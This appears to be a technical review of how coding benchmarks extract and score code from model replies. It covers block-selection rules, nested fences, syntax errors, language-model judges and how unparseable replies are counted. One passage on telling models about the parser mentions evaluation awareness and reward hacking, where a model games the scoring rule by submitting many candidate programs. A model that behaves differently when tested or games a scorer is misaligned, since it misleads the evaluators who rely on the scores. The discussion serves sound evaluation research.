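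The first-block rule works for a model that answers immediately and then adds examples or alternatives, while the last-block rule works for one that revises its code and stops at the final version, as the models that kept reasoning after an inserted closing tag did. A model can do both in one reply, as in the example, and its behavior may change with the prompt, as Haiku's did when the typo rate rose.

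For problems that name the required function, a harness could take the last block that defines it. This would select the corrected function above, even if the draft were longer or the usage example were missing. It would fail if the model gave a correct function and then an inferior alternative. Any rule that takes a single block could fail if the solution is split across blocks, with the imports in one and the function in another.

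### Accepting any block that passes

Testing every block avoids having to choose one, and it was a good way to diagnose the fault in the typo experiment. As a scoring rule, however, it gives the model several attempts. If each block independently has a 40% chance of passing, a reply passes 40% of the time with one block, 64% with two, and 78% with three. The harness would report these results as pass@1, although the model had submitted up to three programs.

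The real gain is likely to be smaller because the blocks in a reply are rarely independent. If one version is based on a wrong reading of the problem, the others probably are too. But the rule still favours models that write more blocks, and it can give credit to a model that writes a correct solution and then replaces it with a wrong one.

Better tests don't solve this problem. LiveCodeBench averages about 17 tests per problem, according to Jain and colleagues, which makes it harder for a wrong program to pass by luck. But when a reply contains several candidate programs, the one that passes may be entirely correct and the score still too generous, because the hidden tests were used to select it. A user who received the same reply would have to choose a program without those tests.

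Haiku's 53% is therefore best read as an upper limit. The researchers recommend treating benchmark scores as lower bounds, since a harness can miss solutions that a model can write. That is reasonable for the 31% from the last-block rule, but not for the 53%, which counts every block. If Haiku meant one particular block as its answer each time, a perfect extractor would probably have given a score between 31% and 53%. The researchers also found that the first-block rule from Inspect Evals would have missed some correct solutions.

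*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* uses a limited version of the same rule. It applies only when a reply to a LiveCodeBench problem ends inside an open block, often because of truncation. The harness then marks the reply correct if either the last complete block or the unfinished one passes, so the model gets at most two attempts. A model that runs out of tokens while rewriting its program can still receive credit for the earlier version.

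The paper applies this rule to the original model and to every method it compares, which removes one source of bias. Some bias could remain because the methods are meant to shorten the model's reasoning. If the original model runs out of tokens more often, it will also get a second attempt more often, and the comparison will understate the benefit of shorter reasoning.

### When a fence closes the wrong block

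All these rules work only if the extractor can tell where each block begins and ends. Nested blocks, such as a fenced program inside a fenced reply, prevent this because the Markdown standard doesn't allow them. A block ends at the first line that contains only a fence that uses the same character as the opening fence and is at least as long, so a fence with a language label can't close a block.

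This invented reply uses three backticks for every fence:

| Line | Text | What the model intended | How a standard parser reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fence with the label `markdown` | Open the outer block | Opens a block |
| 2 | "Here is the function:" | Introduction | Contents of the block |
| 3 | Fence with the label `python` | Open the program's block | Contents of the block |
| 4–5 | The `sum_even` function | Program | Contents of the block |
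| 6 | Fence without a label | Close the program's block | Closes the outer block |
| 7 | "It also works for an empty list." | Remark | Ordinary text |
| 8 | Fence without a label | Close the outer block | Opens a new block |

A standard parser extracts lines 2 to 5 as the first block, and the introduction causes a `SyntaxError`. A regular expression that captures everything between the first two fences extracts only line 2. A regular expression that looks for a fence with a Python label is simpler than the parser, but it captures the whole function because it ignores the outer block and starts at line 3.

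Lee and Kang sent Claude Opus 4.5 a real user's request for a four-slide presentation on bit masks as a Markdown file. The model put the file in a block fenced with three backticks and used three backticks again for the C code on the slides. The fence meant to close the first C example, on line 23 of 95, closed the block holding the whole file. An extractor that followed the standard and took the first block got only the opening material, the first slide and part of the second.

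To measure how often this happens, Lee and Kang built the main part of their LatentMD benchmark from 180 task-language pairs. They combined each pair with three conditions for an outer block (required, forbidden or not mentioned) and four document layouts, some of which had to show raw Markdown code. This produced 2,160 of the benchmark's 4,179 prompts.

When the prompt required an outer block, 95.5% of replies had faulty fences. When it forbade one and the model complied, 8.1% did. With no instruction either way, models added an outer block in 36.9% of replies. Of those, 85.8% had the right content but faulty fences, compared with 8.3% of the replies without an outer block.

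Asking for an outer fence of four backticks instead of three raised the share of replies with correct fences from 10.3% to 32.4%. Many replies still failed, partly because models didn't always make the outer fence longer than the ones inside it.

Lee and Kang also ran the replies through three code extractors. The extractors lost or damaged at least one intended block in 84% to 100% of the faulty replies, depending on the extractor and the type of fence error, compared with 1% to 2% of plain documents with correct fences. These figures include damage to the outer block. A coding benchmark needs only the program, which an extractor may recover even when the rest of the document is broken.

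Newer models have largely stopped adding outer blocks when they reply to this kind of prompt. Lee and Kang tested seven models in July 2026 and found unrequested outer blocks in 0% to 6.4% of replies. When the prompt required an outer block, six of the seven still failed in 96% to 99.7% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 34.7%.

Lee and Kang provide the best estimate for ordinary use, based on 248 requests they selected from public logs of real conversations. Across 16 models, 2.0% of replies had faulty fences. The rate was 17.5% among replies with an unrequested outer block and 0.8% among the rest. All the requests were for Markdown documents likely to contain code, so the rate on a coding benchmark may differ. For current models, nested fences are probably a minor source of extraction errors unless the task asks for a Markdown file or a program that itself contains fences.

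Python has a similar weakness, since the same triple quotation marks open and close a docstring. Lee and Kang asked models to write a function whose docstring mentioned those marks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never produced valid Python on this test, because the marks they wrote ended the docstring too early. Such a program fails even if the extractor copies it exactly. JSON uses different characters to open and close objects, and every model produced valid JSON at every level of nesting.

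### Telling the model how its reply will be parsed

After finding the fault in their harness, the typo researchers suggested telling the model how the harness extracts code or asking it to arrange its code blocks in a particular way. For example, a researcher could tell Haiku in the prompt that only the last block will run, or ask it for the complete solution in a single block. Haiku could then put its usage example before the solution or leave it out.

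The researchers name two drawbacks. The first is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model that knows it is taking a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. This seems a minor concern for BigCodeBench, whose prompts already look like programming exercises. It would matter more in a test of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. An instruction about the reply's layout also needn't mention grading. LiveCodeBench's request for a program between backticks, for example, could come from an ordinary user.

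The second drawback is *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The risk depends on which blocks the rule counts. A model that knows any passing block counts has an incentive to submit as many different programs as it can, whereas knowing that only the last block will run gives it little more than a reason to put its answer there.

Models may also ignore the instruction, as they often did in the translation study by Macedo and colleagues. Lee and Kang tested three hints on prompts that required nested blocks, where the average failure rate without a hint was 96%. Asking for at least four backticks in the outermost fence reduced the rate by 31 percentage points, stating the general rule that outer fences must be longer reduced it by 23, and giving a worked example reduced it by only eight. Models should comply more often when asked to put one program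 in one block, which is much easier, but a harness would still need a rule for replies that don't follow the instruction.

The instruction can also change the code a model writes, as o1-mini's results with two of Aider's edit formats suggest, so an evaluator who adds it to BigCodeBench's prompts shouldn't attribute the whole change in score to better extraction. Running the old and new extractors on the same replies, as the researchers did with Haiku, isolates the effect of the extraction rule.

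## Invalid code that the model itself wrote

Running two extractors on the same replies can also show that extraction was not the problem. A log full of `SyntaxError`s may look like another case of lost code, but models sometimes write programs that Python can't parse. An evaluator who blames the extractor for these excuses the model's own mistakes. This invented reply to the `sum_even` problem consists of one fenced block, shown here without its fences:

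```text
def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0))
```

The last line has an extra closing bracket. Python raises a `SyntaxError`, as it did for the reply that began "Wait, the list could be empty", but here no extraction rule can recover a working program.

Invalid code from the model itself is usually rare in Python. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) found no compile-time errors in Python or JavaScript from any model it tested, but it did find some in Go. An extraction fault is therefore a reasonable first guess when many Python programs fail to parse, though that guess can be badly wrong.

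### A replay in which most programs were invalid

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 Python problems, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. The evaluation compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model without a reasoning mode, with two versions given further reinforcement learning using GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One version's training scores came from running tests, and the other's from a larger language model that judged the code by reading it.

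The original study had saved 32 answers per problem from each model. Fetanat generated 128 per problem, or 53,888 per model, and passed the last fenced code block of each to Python's parser, which checks syntax without running the code.

| Model | Invalid, first run | Invalid, replay | Bracket errors among the replay's invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0.39% | 0.40% | 26 of 216 (12.0%) |
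| Trained on test results | 0.42% | 63.04% | 33,420 of 33,972 (98.4%) |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 0.42% | 66.90% | 35,562 of 36,051 (98.6%) |

The last column combines two parser messages, one for a closing bracket with no opening bracket and one for a closing bracket of the wrong type. One typical line was `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`, which has an extra bracket before the colon.

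The extractor didn't cause these errors. When Fetanat accepted an answer from the judge-trained model if any of its blocks parsed, the valid share rose only from 33.10% to 33.12%, or by about ten answers. This rule was too generous for scoring Haiku, but here it gives an upper limit on what choosing a different block could recover. Only 222 of this model's replies had more than 40 characters outside the fenced code, so there was also little other text to extract.

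The bracket errors also suggest that the model itself wrote the invalid code. An extractor that copies whole lines can add prose or lose part of a program, but it can't insert a bracket in the middle of a line. Truncation doesn't explain the errors either. It tends to leave brackets open, and only one of the judge-trained model's 36,051 invalid answers had that pattern. The median length of these answers was 298 characters, far less than the 1,024-token limit allowed.

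It is less clear whether the training made the models bad at syntax. The same two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) had produced almost no invalid code in the first run, assuming the files had not changed. Nobody had recorded checksums, which would have shown whether they had. Fetanat lists damaged files, a loading fault, a different chat template and changes in decoding among the possible causes. The original Qwen model's stable result doesn't rule out a fault in loading the two trained models, because it came from a public repository and they came from local folders.

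In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the results included Thai characters in replies to English prompts and "obvious syntax errors in code". An extractor would have copied those errors unchanged, but they are weak evidence of how well the model programs when it runs properly.

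### How a judge's score hid the damage

A language model can grade the whole reply without extracting the code, but it can also approve code that doesn't run. Fetanat's main judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, read the problem, a reference solution and the full reply, then returned a verdict without running the code. It approved 83.35% of the judge-trained model's valid answers and 60.56% of its invalid ones. Since most answers were invalid, 59.49% of the answers it approved were programs that couldn't run.

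The headline score barely registered this. Between the two runs, the judge-trained model's valid share fell by more than 66 percentage points, but its pass@32 under the judge fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. Pass@32 needs just one approved answer among 32, and the judge approved many bad answers as well as most of the good ones. The number of attempts matters a great deal, as the replay's scores show:

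| Scoring method | Attempts | Original model | Judge-trained model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 84.12% | 68.10% | 16.01 |
| Judge | 128 | 97.15% | 96.44% | 0.71 |
| Tests | 1 | 33.74% | 11.42% | 22.32 |
| Tests | 128 | 44.18% | 28.27% | 15.91 |

A weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was more sensitive to invalid code. It approved 30.4% of the same invalid answers, and the pass@32 it gave fell by about 16 points between the runs. In a separate check, Fetanat added an extra bracket to nearly all of the original model's saved answers. None of the programs could run, but the stronger judge still gave them a pass@32 of 91.92%.

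Judges miss subtler bugs too. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, reviewed 50 completions that its judge had scored wrongly. The judge had scored 31 of them too high, most often because the code looked plausible but contained a small logical error.

The replay's test results were also flawed. MBPP's prompts omitted the function name that the tests call, so a correct function with another name failed even if it was extracted properly. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. That would raise its combined score from 44% to about 85%, so most of the apparent disagreement between judge and tests came from the prompt.

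### Wrong answers and wrong formats in RepoReasoner

A parser can't determine why valid code or a predicted value is wrong, so some researchers sort failures by hand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, gave seven models tests from real Python projects with one expected value hidden. The models also received the project files that each test used and had to work out the missing value. An answer counted only if its text exactly matched an accepted one. The researchers examined 200 failed predictions:

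| Category | What it covers | Share of a model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting or extraction error | Extra text, fences or line breaks, or the right value written differently | 35.3% for Qwen-2.5-14B, 5.2% for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B |
| Identifier confusion | A variable name or expression instead of its value | 21.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 5.2% for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B |
| Wrong value | A well-formed answer with the wrong content | 50.0–82.9% across the models |

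Wrong values made up at least half of every model's failures, and even a perfect extractor would not have fixed those. One of the two 5.2% figures is probably a misprint. If both were right and the categories covered every failure, wrong values would account for 89.6% of the Coder model's failures, more than the reported maximum.

The first category mixes formatting errors with wrong answers. If a model puts fences around the correct value, a more tolerant extractor can remove them. But in the paper's example, a function returns the string `'abc'` and the model answers `abc`, without quotation marks. Python reads that as a variable name, so the completed test would normally fail with a `NameError`. The model may have understood the function, but its answer was still wrong. Running each completed test would separate the two kinds of error, but Wang and colleagues compared text instead because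 running the tests for every sample would have taken too long.

The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning causes identifier confusion because a model follows the execution so closely that it loses track of what the function finally returns. The evidence is the gap between R1-Distill, a reasoning model, and the Coder model, but the Coder model also had extra training on code. Ordinary Qwen-2.5-14B is a better comparison. If the categories add up to 100%, its share of identifier confusion is at most 14.7%, so R1-Distill does seem more prone to this error.

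However, the sample may be too small to rely on. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200, so the 200 failures were presumably spread over the seven models. An even split would give each model about 29, and the comparison would be between six failures and at most four. Extracting from the wrong place could also produce this pattern, since a reasoning trace mentions many variables and intermediate values that an extractor could mistake for the answer. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they separated traces from answers. Reasoning also doesn't always hurt on this task, since the full DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 69.1%.

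The paper also attributes better formatting to training on code, but the results of its second task, in which models had to list the files that a test runs, cast doubt on that. When about half of the supplied material was relevant, 93.8% of the Coder model's examined failures were empty or unparseable, compared with 77.4% for ordinary Qwen-2.5-14B.

### Does reasoning make the code itself worse?

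Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryCode*, argue that step-by-step reasoning can lower a model's syntactic precision and let text from the problem leak into its code. Their benchmark has 579 sub-problems from 125 industrial programming tasks in Python, C++, MATLAB and Stata, a language for statistics. They classified the failures of Doubao-1.6, a closed model from ByteDance, with thinking off and on:

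| Failure type | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Context confusion, including leaked text | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Misread problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Truncation | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| **Sum** | **43.0%** | **84.1%** |

The paper doesn't explain what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all failures, because those would add up to 100%. They also can't be shares of all sub-problems if each sub-problem has only one label, because Doubao solved 27.7% with thinking on, and 27.7% plus 84.1% is more than 100%.

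Syntax errors roughly doubled, but so did the total number of classified failures, so their share rose only from 10% to 11%. The evidence for leaked text is stronger than the evidence for the claim about syntax, because context confusion rose from 4% of classified failures to 35%.

Doubao's overall score on sub-problems nevertheless rose with thinking, from 24.4% to 27.7%. This score gives all four languages equal weight, although Stata seems to have had only six sub-problems in the test set (every model's Stata score is a multiple of one sixth). Two extra Stata solutions account for the whole rise. Without Stata, the average fell from 32.6% to 25.8%, because MATLAB dropped from 46.4% to 15.7% while Python and C++ improved by a few points. A general loss of precision should have lowered all three scores. The MATLAB drop could mean that Doubao reasons badly about MATLAB or that the harness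 mishandled its MATLAB replies.

The paper's example of leaked text is a C++ program with the line "Background: NDVI (Normalized Difference..." between its opening declarations and its main function. NDVI is a measure of vegetation used in satellite imaging. Claude Opus 4.5's program for the same problem contains a similar explanation, but in a comment, which the compiler ignores. Doubao may have left out the comment signs. Or it may have put the declarations and the function in separate fenced blocks with the explanation between them, and an extractor that deleted only the fences would then have joined all three. Zeng and colleagues don't describe their extractor, so it's unclear which happened.

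The paper proposes two causes inside the model. One is overactive *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that help a model copy earlier text. The other is decay in the *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already processed. The paper reports no measurements of either, and Doubao's weights aren't public. The failure counts would be the same if both explanations were false.

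At least one of the errors attributed to the cache may have a simpler cause. Doubao's program failed because it defined a data structure that already existed. The printed excerpt defines each structure only once, but IndustryCode's prompts include code from earlier steps. If the harness also joined that code to the new reply, a structure in both parts would be defined twice. Claude avoided the clash by defining its structures inside the function.

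### How to attribute a syntax error

The easiest check is to extract the saved replies again under another rule. If many failures disappear, the original rule caused them. If almost none do, as in the replay, the choice of block can't explain them. The result limits how much extraction could have contributed to the loss, as the count of QwQ's malformed replies did on Aider. However, trying every fenced block won't help if the model wrote its code without fences, or if the serving software removed part of the reply before the harness saved it.

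Python's error messages and line numbers give further clues:

| Pattern in the failures | More likely cause |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax on the first line, which is an English sentence | Extraction |
| Surplus bracket within a line of code | Model or serving software |
| Bracket or quotation mark still open at the end of the program | Truncation, or an extractor that stopped early |
| Missing import | Model, or an extractor that took only one of several blocks |

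Clustering alone doesn't show whether the model or the extractor caused the errors. Surplus brackets dominated the replay, but an extractor that always includes the introductory sentence would produce an equally uniform log. Ordinary model errors cluster too. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) traces errors in model-written code to a few recurring mechanisms and finds that many compilation errors come from incomplete programs.

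In one IndustryCode example, Doubao and Claude both failed with an "incomplete type" error for C++'s file-reading class, which usually means the program lacks a particular header line. Zeng and colleagues attribute the errors to limits in how both models track definitions, but when two unrelated models make the same unusual mistake, the prompt or harness is worth checking first.

Evaluators still need to read the raw replies to see whether there was a correct program to extract. A modest random sample can be enough to rule out a large extraction problem. If an evaluator reads *n* failed replies and finds no extraction errors, the true share among all failures is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), or about 10% for 30 replies and 1% for 300. The sample should come from one model at a time, because a pooled sample can hide a fault that affects only one model, as nearly happened with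 Mixtral's re-wrapped code.

Switching off the same model's reasoning is the least conclusive check because it changes the code as well as the layout of the reply. In Arimbur's tests, Qwen3 32B did worse on HumanEval with thinking on. But *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) reports that thinking improved the model's results on HumanEval Pro, a harder relative of HumanEval, and on a set of real Python bugs. Thinking is therefore less likely to have damaged the model's programming in Arimbur's tests, although the two studies used different tasks and prompts.

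Replies without reasoning may also have format problems. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a study of evasive answers by politicians, Qwen3-32B gave unusable output in 117 of 308 cases with thinking off and in none of 100 with it on. Reasoning can also move into the visible answer, as it did with Qwen3. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found the same in models that handle both images and text.

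The comparison is more informative if the evaluator also re-extracts the code in both conditions. If reasoning lowers the score under one extraction rule but not under a better one, the first rule caused the drop. Reasoning probably affected what the model wrote if syntax errors are still more common with reasoning in code that the harness copied intact. For Doubao, the evaluator would check whether the NDVI sentence was already inside the fenced program in the raw reply.

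## Studies that log, check and report their own extraction

An extraction failure is easier to trace to its cause if the harness recorded how it extracted each answer during the original run. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, kept such a record for 22,140 replies. They tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, which adds EvalPlus's extra tests to HumanEval, and varied the output format (free-form, JSON or XML), the role assigned to the model, and the urgency of the request. Each factor had three levels, which made 27 versions of the prompt for each problem.

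### Logging the extraction method

The extractor's first step depends on the format that the prompt asked for, and each format has at least one fallback:

| Requested format | First attempt | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | Parse the reply as JSON | Search for the key, repair the JSON, treat the reply as plain text |
| XML | Take the code from the expected tags | Treat the reply as plain text |
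| Free-form | Look for a code fence | Look for a function definition by its indentation |

For every reply, the harness logs which method produced the code.

The JSON replies had an unusual fault. A JSON string can't contain a real line break, so a model has to write each one as a backslash followed by the letter n. Some replies contained two backslashes instead, as in this invented example:

```text
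{"code": "def sum_even(nums):\\n    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)"}
```

When a newline in JSON-encoded code is escaped twice, as `\\n`, the JSON parser turns the two backslashes into one literal backslash. The code becomes a single line of text with `\n` in the middle, and Python raises a `SyntaxError`. Jadhav and colleagues report that these double-escaped newlines bring pass rates close to zero unless the extractor corrects them, but give no exact figure.

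A count of parsing failures would miss this fault, because the reply is valid JSON and the parser returns some text. Comparing pass rates across extraction methods would reveal it. If answers from direct JSON parsing almost never pass and those from other methods often do, the direct method is the first thing to check.

Repairing a program by replacing every `\n` with a line break can introduce errors. Python code may contain `"\n".join(lines)`, and a real line break inside those quotation marks is a syntax error. It is safer to decode the string a second time, and only when the first pass produced no line breaks.

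Jadhav and colleagues don't publish how many answers came from each method, and two of their results are hard to interpret without those counts. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with the plainest prompt but about 88% with JSON or XML. They suggest that a fixed output template suits a model that reasons before it answers. But o3-mini scored at least 77% with every other prompt, including those that left the format free and added only a role or a note of urgency. A template can't explain the gains from prompts that left the format free. o3-mini may have answered the plainest prompt in a layout that the free-form extractor handled badly, and checking the log could confirm or rule this out.

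The study's main finding has a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with the plainest prompt, 79.3% when the prompt also asked for JSON, and 82.9% when extreme urgency was the only addition. The separate effects of JSON, an expert role and moderate urgency add up to a predicted score of 85.4% for all three together, but the model scored 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the 12.2-point shortfall to interference between the instructions. Yet the model solved only one fewer problem with the combined prompt than with the plainest one.

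Extraction could account for part of the shortfall. Suppose the plainest prompt scores eight points lower because its answers have a layout that causes extraction to fail, and adding either JSON or urgency fixes the layout. Each would then appear to add eight points, but using both would also add only eight. Extraction can't explain the whole shortfall, because the combined prompt should then have kept the eight-point gain.

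### Scores before and after a repair

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for the same outputs, which shows how much a score depends on the extractor. Diffusion language models work on a whole sequence at once and fill in or replace tokens over several rounds, so they can revise a program instead of writing it from left to right. Zhang and colleagues took working Python programs, changed one token in each so that it failed its tests, and measured how often a model restored a passing program. One experiment used 3,184 broken programs from HumanEval, MBPP and the extended versions of both.

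In this experiment, they compared the open model LLaDA-8B-Base with two versions that they had trained further on code. One received standard training. The other received corrective training, which also teaches the model to recognise wrong tokens. Both trained versions had learned to write code fences from their training data, and the harness ran each revised program as it stood, so a fence anywhere caused a `SyntaxError`. The repair cuts the program off at the first fence. These are the results after one round of revision:

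| Model | HumanEval+ programs with a fence | Raw pass@1 | Repaired pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Standard training | 78.7% | 47.5% | 60.0% |
| Corrective training | 94.9% | 53.0% | 72.5% |

The original model ranks first on the raw scores and last on the repaired ones. The repair also raises the score of the researchers' own method the most, by 19.5 points, so readers have reason to ask how the researchers chose the repair.

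Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by counting fences rather than by the scores it produces. The original model wrote no fences in its 6,368 outputs across two settings, so the rule removed none of its code. The trained models' fences were concentrated in HumanEval+, where every function body in the test set begins with a blank line and ends with two line breaks. The models could edit these empty positions and put fences there. On the other three datasets, at most 8.9% of programs contained a fence. These counts would be the same whichever model the rule favoured, whereas an evaluator who tries several rules and keeps the one with the best scores may just be selecting a flattering result.

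The other three datasets also provide a check that barely depends on the repair. Their raw scores put the models in the same order as the repaired scores do, averaging 53.3% for the original model, 59.2% after standard training and 69.9% after corrective training.

The rule failed when the models had four rounds instead of one. The corrective model's repaired score on HumanEval+ fell from 74.2% to 37.5%. In 221 of 511 programs, it had put an opening fence before the code, so cutting at the first fence left nothing to run. Zhang and colleagues then scored the same programs with two more tolerant rules:

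| Rule | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at the first fence | 74.2% | 37.5% |
| Delete the fences and keep the code | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Also delete a leftover line saying `python` | 78.7% | 75.6% |

Most of the apparent collapse came from the repair, and only about three points remained under the last rule. Zhang and colleagues wrote the new rules after discovering the fault, so they kept the original rule for their main results and presented the new ones as a diagnosis.

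Re-scoring also revealed some noise in the tests. Of 12,469 programs whose text was identical under the first two rules, seven switched between pass and fail because of timeouts. A difference of one or two programs between extraction rules may therefore come from timeouts rather than extraction.

In a separate test, the models wrote MBPP+ programs from scratch, and better extraction helped the original model. With a filter that only removed code fences, it scored 38.1%, against 31.5% for a corrective version trained on a different dataset. With a more thorough cleaning tool, the original model rose to 52.9% and the corrective version stayed at 31.5%, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 21.4 points. The original model often kept writing after its solution, and the more thorough tool removed the excess.

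### Checking a parser by hand

The next two studies concern answers other than code, but their methods apply to coding benchmarks too. In Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the test was basic mathematics, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. They gave 53 models 14 kinds of task and asked for each answer in a LaTeX box. Their parser looks for the box first, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for code blocks, and finally for a usable value in the last lines. They checked it by hand on 500 replies:

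| Method | Share of replies | Successful extraction | Wrong answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 68.4% | 94.2% | 0.3% |
| Answer phrase | 22.3% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Code block | 5.1% | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Last lines | 4.2% | 72.1% | 8.7% |
| **Whole parser** | **100%** | **98.7%** | **0.9%** |

The last-lines method extracted a wrong answer 29 times as often as the box method, so a model that often doesn't box its answer will have more correct answers lost to extraction errors. The rates for each method show this, but the overall rate could hide it, just as the high extraction rate in the 2024 translation study hid the failure on Mixtral.

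The 98.7% figure is doubtful. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of replies out of 500, and the paper repeats it for a set of more than 5,000 replies and for all 2.1 million. Weighting the four methods by their share of replies gives a success rate of 91.6%, although later methods may have extracted code from some replies that earlier ones missed. The paper also attributes 47%, 31% and 22% of the failures to three causes, but 1.3% of 500 is six or seven replies, which can't be split into those percentages.

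The definition of a success is also unclear. Srivastava and colleagues define it as an extracted answer that matches the "ground truth", which could mean the correct answer to the problem or the answer that the model gave. Checking a parser requires comparing its output with the model's answer. If a model says that 7 + 5 is 13, a parser that returns 13 has worked properly.

This matters more because they leave unparseable replies out of the accuracy calculation. According to the paper, the parser accepts a list only if it is sorted correctly, and a quotient only if it is close to the true result. A wrong answer to such a task would then count as unparseable and be left out of the score, so any model that sorted at least one list correctly would score 100% on sorting. The paper's pseudocode conflicts with this description because it includes every reply in the total.

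Srivastava and colleagues defend excluding the failures by calling them "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations", but that is a better argument for counting them as wrong. The failures included replies that gave contradictory answers or repeated one character endlessly, and neither kind answers the question.

### Failure rates by model and task

A single failure rate for a whole benchmark can also hide large differences between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 multiple-choice, reading and mathematics benchmarks. It reports parsing failure rates for three of the model families, by model size and task type. The prompt required a last line beginning "Final answer:", and a regular expression extracted the text that followed.

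On mathematics, the expression failed on more than 60% of Llama 3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen3 32B's. On the other two types of task, medium-sized and large models often had failure rates near zero. Truncation may have caused some of the mathematics failures, since the token limit was 2,048.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also had a larger language model label every reply as right or wrong. Its labels agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 judgements. These labels let them divide each model's lost accuracy into two parts: correct replies from which the expression extracted nothing, and errors in comparing the extracted text with the reference answer. The second part is a net figure because the comparison can also accept wrong answers.

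| Model and task | Points lost with nothing extracted | Points lost in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, mathematics | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, reading | 0.0 | 28.7 |

A low parsing failure rate doesn't show that the scores are sound. Gemma followed the format almost perfectly on the reading tasks but still lost 28.7 points, often because its final answer was too wordy to match a short reference. On multiple choice, Qwen3 32B fell nearly 18 places among the 36 models, although parsing failures lowered its score by only half a point.

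### Which replies belong in the denominator

The score depends on how an evaluator handles replies without extractable code. NovelAPIBench runs an empty program in their place, so they fail. Srivastava and colleagues say they exclude such replies. According to *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), standard multiple-choice evaluations pick an option at random when they can't extract an answer, but this has no useful equivalent for code.

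Let *N* be the number of replies, *P* the number that pass, and *U* the number from which the extractor gets nothing. Suppose that *N* = 1,000, *P* = 640 and *U* = 120:

| Treatment of unextractable replies | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | *P*/*N* | 64.0% |
| Exclude them | *P*/(*N* − *U*) | 72.7% |
| Assume that all were correct | (*P* + *U*)/*N* | 76.0% |

The first formula suits a benchmark that tests whether other software can use the output directly, but a poor extractor then lowers the score of a good programmer. The second formula tries to estimate programming ability without that penalty, but it relies on a strong assumption about the missing replies. If a share *r* of them contain a correct solution, a perfect extractor would produce the score

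$$\frac{P + rU}{N}$$

This equals *P*/(*N* − *U*) only if *r* is also *P*/(*N* − *U*), which is 72.7% here. Excluding the missing replies therefore assumes that they are correct as often as the rest.

The mathematics results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that unparseable replies can be correct much less often than parseable ones. Qwen3 32B lost 2.6 points because about 20% of its replies could not be parsed, so only about 13% of those replies were correct. For Llama 3 70B, the share was below half. In the example, these values of *r* give scores of about 65.6% and at most 69.8%, both below the 72.7% from excluding the replies. The shares could differ for code, but hard problems are more likely to produce long traces that use up the token limit, so unextractable replies will probably contain fewer correct solutions there too.

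Excluding missing replies also rewards a model for not answering. If all 120 missing replies belong to problems the model can't solve, it scores 72.7% by writing no programs for them, whereas writing wrong ones would lower its score to 64.0%.

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. A second model that passes 700 of the 1,000 problems and always provides extractable code scores 70.0% under every formula. It ranks above the first model if replies without extractable code count as failures, and below it if the evaluator excludes them. Publishing *N*, *P* and *U* lets readers calculate all three scores.

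Even (*P* + *U*)/*N* isn't an upper limit, because *U* includes only replies from which the extractor returned nothing. If the extractor returns an abandoned draft or a usage example instead of the solution, that code fails the tests and the failure looks like a capability error. The worked example has 240 failures outside *U*. If 50 of those replies contain a correct solution that the extractor missed, the model could score as high as 81.0% with a perfect extractor.

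A more tolerant extractor can make this harder to see. If it falls back to the whole reply, it returns something unless the reply is empty, so *U* is close to zero and all three formulas give nearly the same score, no matter how many programs the extractor has damaged.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether an answer is correct. They first used it only when the regular expression found nothing, which raised agreement with their labels on multiple-choice tasks from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using it on every reply raised agreement to 97.7%. Most of the scoring errors were therefore in replies from which the expression had extracted something, and a count of missing answers would not include them.

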